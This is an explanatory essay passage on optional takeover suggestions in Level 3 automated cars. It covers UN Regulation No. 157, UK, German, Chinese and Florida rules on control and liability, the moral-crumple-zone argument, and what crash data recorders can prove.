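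Ambiguity is easier to deal with. Taylor's drivers could refuse, but nothing in "please take over" indicated that. A better message would state what happens if the driver does nothing, such as "Staying on the motorway unless you take over". Its tone matters too. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) exposed 38 drivers in a simulated automated car to two display failures. More drivers took over and stopped their other task when a ransomware message appeared on the screen than when the turn signals silently disappeared from it. An alarming display could similarly make an optional takeover feel compulsory. Accepting or declining may also change who is legally responsible, but that is a separate question.

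Needless handovers are probably the strongest reason to limit suggestions. Each one interrupts the driver, who may have been reading a moment earlier, and gives them control of a car that was driving competently. A single needless handover on a clear road may carry little risk, since nothing forces the driver to brake or swerve, but it has no safety benefit.

A suggestion to take over makes most sense for an exit on a route that the driver has entered, because the route confirms that the exit is relevant. It makes less sense for rain that may soon pass, where an early notice or a monitoring request is enough. Even at an exit, the car probably does not need to repeat a suggestion that the driver has declined on ten previous commutes.

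## Can a mere suggestion transfer control and responsibility?

A takeover suggestion cannot transfer control or responsibility by itself, because the car keeps driving if the driver does nothing. Accepting the suggestion can give the driver control of the car and the duty to drive that comes with it. It is less clear who should be responsible for a crash a few seconds after the driver accepts, and the law differs between countries.

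### Control, duty and liability

Whoever is steering and setting the speed has physical control. The duty to drive is the obligation to steer, set the speed and watch the road. Liability determines who faces punishment or pays compensation after a crash.

Duty, control and liability can transfer at different moments. When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the driver has a duty to respond while the car still has control. Control passes when the driver steers, perhaps five seconds later. If the car then hits a truck because the automation had been following it too closely, the manufacturer may still be liable, even though the driver was holding the wheel. At Level 2, the driver has the duty throughout, even while the car steers.

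Liability can also be split. A court may acquit a driver of careless driving while an insurer compensates the injured person and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer.

### Five conditions for a fair transfer

A transfer initiated by the car should meet five conditions. The driver should understand the prompt, be able to drive, have enough time, and accept control by a deliberate act. The automation should keep driving until the driver accepts, or stop the car safely. No law lists the conditions in this form, but there is a good reason for each.

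Drivers need to understand what the car will do if they do nothing, and what they will have to do if they accept the suggestion to take over. If a driver mistakes "Exit ahead: take over if you want to leave the motorway" for an order, they have not really chosen to drive. A driver who takes over but expects the car to keep controlling its speed has agreed only to steer.

Ability matters because giving a duty to someone who cannot perform it protects nobody. A drunk driver is to blame for being unable to drive and can justifiably be punished, but that blame does not justify giving them control of a moving car.

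Even a sober, alert driver can have too little time to take over. Drivers who have been reading may need 15 seconds or more before they watch the road as they normally would, and if the prompt is optional, they also need time to decide whether to follow it.

The driver has to accept control by a deliberate act because silence is ambiguous. A driver who does not respond may be refusing, thinking, asleep or unable to hear the prompt over loud music. If silence counted as acceptance, the car would transfer control to the drivers least likely to be ready for it.

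The other four conditions would achieve little without the last, because a driver cannot freely decline the suggestion if the only alternative is a car that nobody is driving.

These conditions should apply when the car starts the transfer, not whenever a driver intervenes. If a driver brakes for a ladder that the car has missed, the car should let them, even if they had almost no time. People disagree about whether an accepted suggestion counts as a transfer started by the car.

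### What ends automated driving under Regulation No. 157

United Nations Regulation No. 157 includes the last two conditions. The automation stays on until the driver ends it by one of a few actions or the car has stopped by itself, although manufacturers may use special strategies after severe failures. Which actions count depends on whether a takeover request is active.

| What the driver does | No takeover request | During a takeover request |
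|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Automation continues | The car eventually stops by itself |
| Takes hold of the wheel | Automation continues | Automation ends if the system confirms that the driver is attentive |
| Holds the wheel and steers firmly enough, or overrides the system by braking or accelerating | Automation ends | Automation ends |
| Uses the off switch while in control of the steering | Automation ends | Automation ends |
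| Brakes without holding the wheel | The car slows; above a threshold, a request starts | The car slows; the request continues |
| Switches on the indicator | A request starts | The request continues |

The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press or a long one. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, control never passes to them, because the automation switches off only once the car has stopped.

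A suggestion is not a takeover request, so the middle column applies. A driver who responds to a suggestion by gripping the wheel and looking at the road has not taken over, although the same response to a request would end the automation. This suits an optional prompt, because people may take hold of the wheel while they decide, but they may not remember that suggestions and requests work differently. The regulation requires a visual signal when the automation ends, plus a sound unless the driver was responding to a request that already included one. A driver who accepts a suggestion will therefore hear a sound when the automation ends.

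A driver who accepts an exit suggestion by switching on the indicator starts a takeover request that the car cannot withdraw. If the driver then changes their mind and goes back to reading, the car will stop, possibly on the motorway. A manufacturer could avoid this by telling drivers to take control before they indicate, but many people would naturally indicate first.

The regulation also prohibits the system from switching itself off just before a crash, even when it may be unable to avoid the collision. If the driver tries to switch it off during an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay deactivation until the danger of a collision has passed. After a takeover, automatic emergency braking stays available, and the car may gradually reduce its steering support.

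### How national laws treat a suggestion

Regulation No. 157 governs how the car behaves. National law determines what the driver must do and who is liable.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who could control the vehicle but is not doing so while an authorised feature is engaged. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user-in-charge generally commits no offence for how the vehicle drives. The immunity does not cover their own condition, so prosecutors could still charge a drunk user-in-charge.

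The immunity ends when the car has issued a valid "transition demand" and the time allowed for responding has run out, unless the offence results from certain failures by the car to meet its authorisation requirements. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing on the new law, defines a transition demand as a timed demand requiring the user to take control. A suggestion has no deadline and doesn't require the user to take control, so a user who ignores it should keep the immunity.

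The Act also protects drivers just after they take over. If an offence results from something the car did while they were the user-in-charge, they are guilty only if it also results from their own driving falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". The rule applies whatever prompted the takeover, so it would also cover someone who accepted a suggestion. The section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that defines the user-in-charge did not come into force when the Act became law in May 2024.

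German law treats the person as the driver throughout. Under the Road Traffic Act, anyone who activates Level 3 automation and uses it to control the vehicle is a driver, even when not steering (Haufe, *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*). *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, summarises this driver's duties under § 1b. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must take over immediately if the system asks them to, or if they recognise, or should recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist. A paper from the Deutscher Bundestag itself explains that "immediately" means without culpable delay, which depends on the case.

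In Germany, a suggestion probably does not trigger the duty to respond to the system, because it leaves the choice to the driver. A court might disagree if the message sounded like an instruction. The duty to notice that conditions have changed could matter more. Suppose the car displays "Heavy rain ahead: consider taking over" and the driver reads it and declines. If the rain then ends the operating domain, the driver will find it harder to argue that they could not have known. A suggestion might therefore affect a driver's liability even when they decline it.

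The Act is also vague about timing. Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, responded to the original bill in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), objecting that the bill did not define when a takeover request is timely.

Who was driving matters less to the victim of a crash. The research service explains that the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable regardless of fault, and that victims can claim directly from the insurer. The driver is also liable unless they can prove they took proper care. German courts may get few chances to apply these rules to Level 3, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop it from their ranges.

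Under China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law, responsibility depends on whether the automation is on. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for handling any traffic violation that occurs while the autonomous driving function is active, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026), unless they prove that the violation was unrelated to the function, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). When the function is off, the ordinary rules for drivers apply, according to the unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*. A suggestion to take over would therefore not change who is responsible if the driver ignored it, but responsibility could move from the manufacturer to the driver as soon as the driver accepted it.

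Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) reports that manufacturers would also be responsible for accidents, but this probably overstates the draft. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the provisions, told Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) that the provisions do not fully address compensation, product liability or criminal liability. Zheng also said that liability during the handover is unresolved. The draft may not cover Level 3, since Sixth Tone describes the autonomous vehicles in the draft as able to perform all driving tasks continuously without a driver.

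Existing Chinese criminal law may be lenient towards the person in the driver's seat. In *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, an article on manufacturers' criminal liability, Pi Yong argues that someone who does not take over, or who takes over but can no longer change the outcome, commits no offence of negligence unless the law specifically creates one.

Florida's traffic code generally treats an engaged automated driving system as the operator of the vehicle, whether or not a person is on board. A suggestion to take over does not disengage the system, so the system remains the operator, but accepting the suggestion makes the driver the operator. As in China's draft, the legal change is abrupt, although the driver regains awareness of the traffic gradually.

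The burden of proof also differs. In the UK, a driver who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. In Germany, the driver must prove that they were careful. Under China's draft, the manufacturer must prove that a violation was unrelated to the automation. Who bears the burden may decide the case when a driver accepted a suggestion seconds before a crash, because the evidence is in a car that the manufacturer designed.

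### Accepted, ignored, half-accepted and declined

Suppose the driver from the earlier examples is reading while the car travels at 120 km/h, and the car suggests taking over for the exit. The driver steers, the automation ends, and the car crashes three seconds later, after travelling another 100 metres. The driver had control and the duty to drive, but liability should depend on what caused the crash.

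The UK rule on recent takeovers would protect the driver if the automation had left too small a gap to the truck ahead and they braked as well as anyone could. It would not protect them if they changed lanes without checking the mirror and hit a motorcycle, because that crash resulted from their own steering. Even if they had only just looked up, nothing forced them to accept control before they were ready. There would still be a case against the manufacturer if the car had handed control to someone visibly looking at a magazine. China's draft and Florida's code would treat a human as the driver in both crashes, although a product defect claim against the manufacturer might still be possible.

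If the driver ignores the suggestion, neither control nor responsibility transfers. The car drives past the exit, and if it then crashes into a stopped vehicle, the manufacturer cannot reasonably blame the driver for not taking over. The FIA argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is performing the driving task. The German duty to notice obvious changes is an exception, but a missed exit on a dry motorway would not trigger it.

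A driver who touches the wheel without deciding to take over is the most dangerous case, because the driver and the system may both misidentify who is driving. Under Regulation No. 157, the automation stays on after a touch. A driver who thinks they are now in charge will probably notice when the wheel resists, but one who pulls a little harder may pass the threshold and switch the automation off while still undecided. The relevant questions in UK law would be whether the feature was still engaged and whether the person was controlling the car. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must specify how the driver engages and disengages the feature. A touch could therefore have different legal effects in different cars, which is a good reason to require a clearer action, such as pressing a button marked "I'll drive".

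In the last case, the car is a minute from roadworks when it suggests that the driver take over. The driver declines, and the operating domain then ends. The car must still issue a takeover request and give the driver the full time to respond. The manufacturer should not be able to count the minute since the suggestion towards the time budget, because the driver was entitled to spend it reading. If the driver also ignores the request, the car stops by itself.

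In the UK, that driver would lose the immunity once the transition period ended. Under the Act, they would then be judged like any driver who behaved the same way, and a driver who keeps reading is clearly not driving carefully. However, the car's own movements would not count as theirs. They would lose protection because they ignored the request, so their earlier refusal of the suggestion should make no difference.

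### Is accepting a suggestion a free choice?

One argument for treating an accepted suggestion as an ordinary takeover is that drivers may take over at any time without a prompt. A driver who takes the wheel to overtake a slow truck is clearly responsible for the overtaking. A suggestion gives the driver more information without removing any options. A driver who knows that the car will continue safely can check the mirrors, wait, or refuse. If the manufacturer remained responsible, drivers would have less reason to check before accepting, and manufacturers would have a reason to stop offering useful prompts.

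The opposing argument is that the manufacturer chooses when the prompt appears, how it sounds and what it says. Drivers in Taylor's experiment accepted nearly all the requests they were free to refuse. A driver who decides unprompted to overtake has usually been watching the road, whereas a suggestion may reach someone who has not looked up for ten minutes. If liability depends only on who was in control at the moment of the crash, a manufacturer could reduce its liability by suggesting a takeover whenever driving becomes difficult.

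Suppose a fleet's cars face a million difficult merges a year, and the automation would crash in one in 100,000 of them, causing 10 crashes. Drivers who have just looked up would crash in one in 50,000. If the cars suggest a takeover every time and 90% of drivers accept, the drivers cause 18 crashes and the automation causes one. Total crashes rise from 10 to 19, but the manufacturer is responsible for only one instead of 10.

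If drivers were instead twice as safe as the automation, the same policy would reduce the total to between five and six. The manufacturer would again be responsible for only one. A rule based only on who was in control therefore rewards the manufacturer equally for a harmful suggestion and a helpful one.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this worry. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public blame fell on their mistakes.

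The comparison fits an urgent takeover request better than a suggestion, because the pilots could not decline. More fundamentally, the idea describes blame that falls on the wrong person, so we cannot use it to identify the right one. To show that a driver is a moral crumple zone, we must first show that they had too little control to deserve the blame, and the five conditions are one way to do that. A driver who understood an exit suggestion, took 20 seconds to look around and then pressed a button had plenty of control, while one who obeyed an ambiguous chime within a second had much less.

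The theory of meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018, addresses the broader question of when people are in control of an automated system at all. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, describe its "tracking" condition, under which a system should respond to the relevant human reasons. The theory also has a "tracing" condition, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

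A car that suggests the exit because the driver wants to go home, and keeps driving if they decline, tracks the driver's reasons well, but a car that hands control to a driver who has misunderstood the prompt does not. The tracing condition is harder to apply, because a driver may understand in general what Level 3 can do without knowing what is in the next lane. An engineer who understands the system could also satisfy the condition, so it does not settle whether the driver, the engineer or the company should be held responsible for a crash.

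Human reasons also conflict. The driver wants to take the exit, while the motorcyclist alongside wants the car to stay in its lane. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about a similar conflict, in which an automated car could overtake a cyclist only by crossing a solid line. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about traffic rules. Applied to takeovers, which the experts were not discussing, the same priority would mean delaying a handover the driver has requested if the driver has clearly not looked at the road.

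The best way to settle the dispute is probably to ask whether the automation could have continued safely without the driver. If so, the suggestion was optional, and a driver who deliberately accepted it should be responsible for their own driving mistakes. Otherwise, the prompt was effectively a takeover request, and the driver should get the warning time and legal protection that come with one. In both cases, the manufacturer should remain responsible for the situation in which it handed over the car and for checking that the driver was ready.

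This test would be hard to apply after a crash because nobody can observe what the automation would have done. Investigators would have to reconstruct it from sensor data or a simulation. The manufacturer would be best placed to do this and would have an interest in the result.

### What the recorded data can prove

Cars approved under Regulation No. 157 must carry a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the automation starts and ends, and which driver input ended it. It also records each takeover request and its reason, as well as automatic stops, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and any driver input that the automation suppressed. If several events share a timestamp, their order must be clear. Investigators can therefore usually use the record to establish whether the automation was on at the moment of a crash and whether the driver or the car switched the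 automation off.

The record is less useful for judging a recent takeover, because each timestamp needs to be accurate only to within one second. If the automation is recorded as ending at 14:00:10 and the car as crashing at 14:00:13, the true interval could be anywhere from one to five seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in one second and 167 metres in five. The error in the interval will be smaller if the clock is off by the same amount both times. If the car also has an event data recorder, which stores data from around a crash, investigators must be able to retrieve its data together with the automation's entries from the preceding 30 seconds.

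The regulation does not require an entry for a takeover suggestion, which is a bigger gap for this question. The record would show that the driver steered and the automation ended, just as it would if the driver had taken over unprompted. Investigators must be able to identify the software the car was running, so they could find out which messages it was able to display, but they could not tell from the required entries whether it displayed one.

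The required entries also leave out where the driver was looking and whether they understood the message. A driver is permitted to end the automation by taking hold of the wheel during a request, but the 2023 text does not include this in its listed reasons for the automation ending. Even a perfect steering record would show only what the driver's hands did, so a driver who meant to accept and one who pulled on the wheel while reaching for a bag could leave the same entry.

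Germany also requires Level 3 cars to store data as evidence. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages list the car's position, when and for how long the driver used the system, and any takeover requests. In China, the draft law covers police retrieval of vehicle data after a crash. Caixin Global's *China raises safety bar for level 3 autonomous cars* (2026) reported in February that draft safety rules, due to take effect in July 2027, would require Level 3 cars to have a data storage system. Zheng warned that manufacturers could deactivate a system or tamper with it to avoid liability, and said the rules on tampering and data retention periods need clarification. Regulation No. 157 requires protection against manipulation but allows new entries to overwrite the oldest ones once the storage is full.

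Recording suggestions would take little storage. A note in the regulation mentions a possible capacity of 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, or about 14 a day. Two suggestions a day, each recorded with the driver's response, would add four timestamps a day, and the storage would then last about four and a half months. Each entry should include the suggestion's wording, the time, the driver's response and whether the system judged the driver attentive. The record would show whether the car had invited the driver to drive and how long the driver took to accept, though it would not prove what the driver was thinking.
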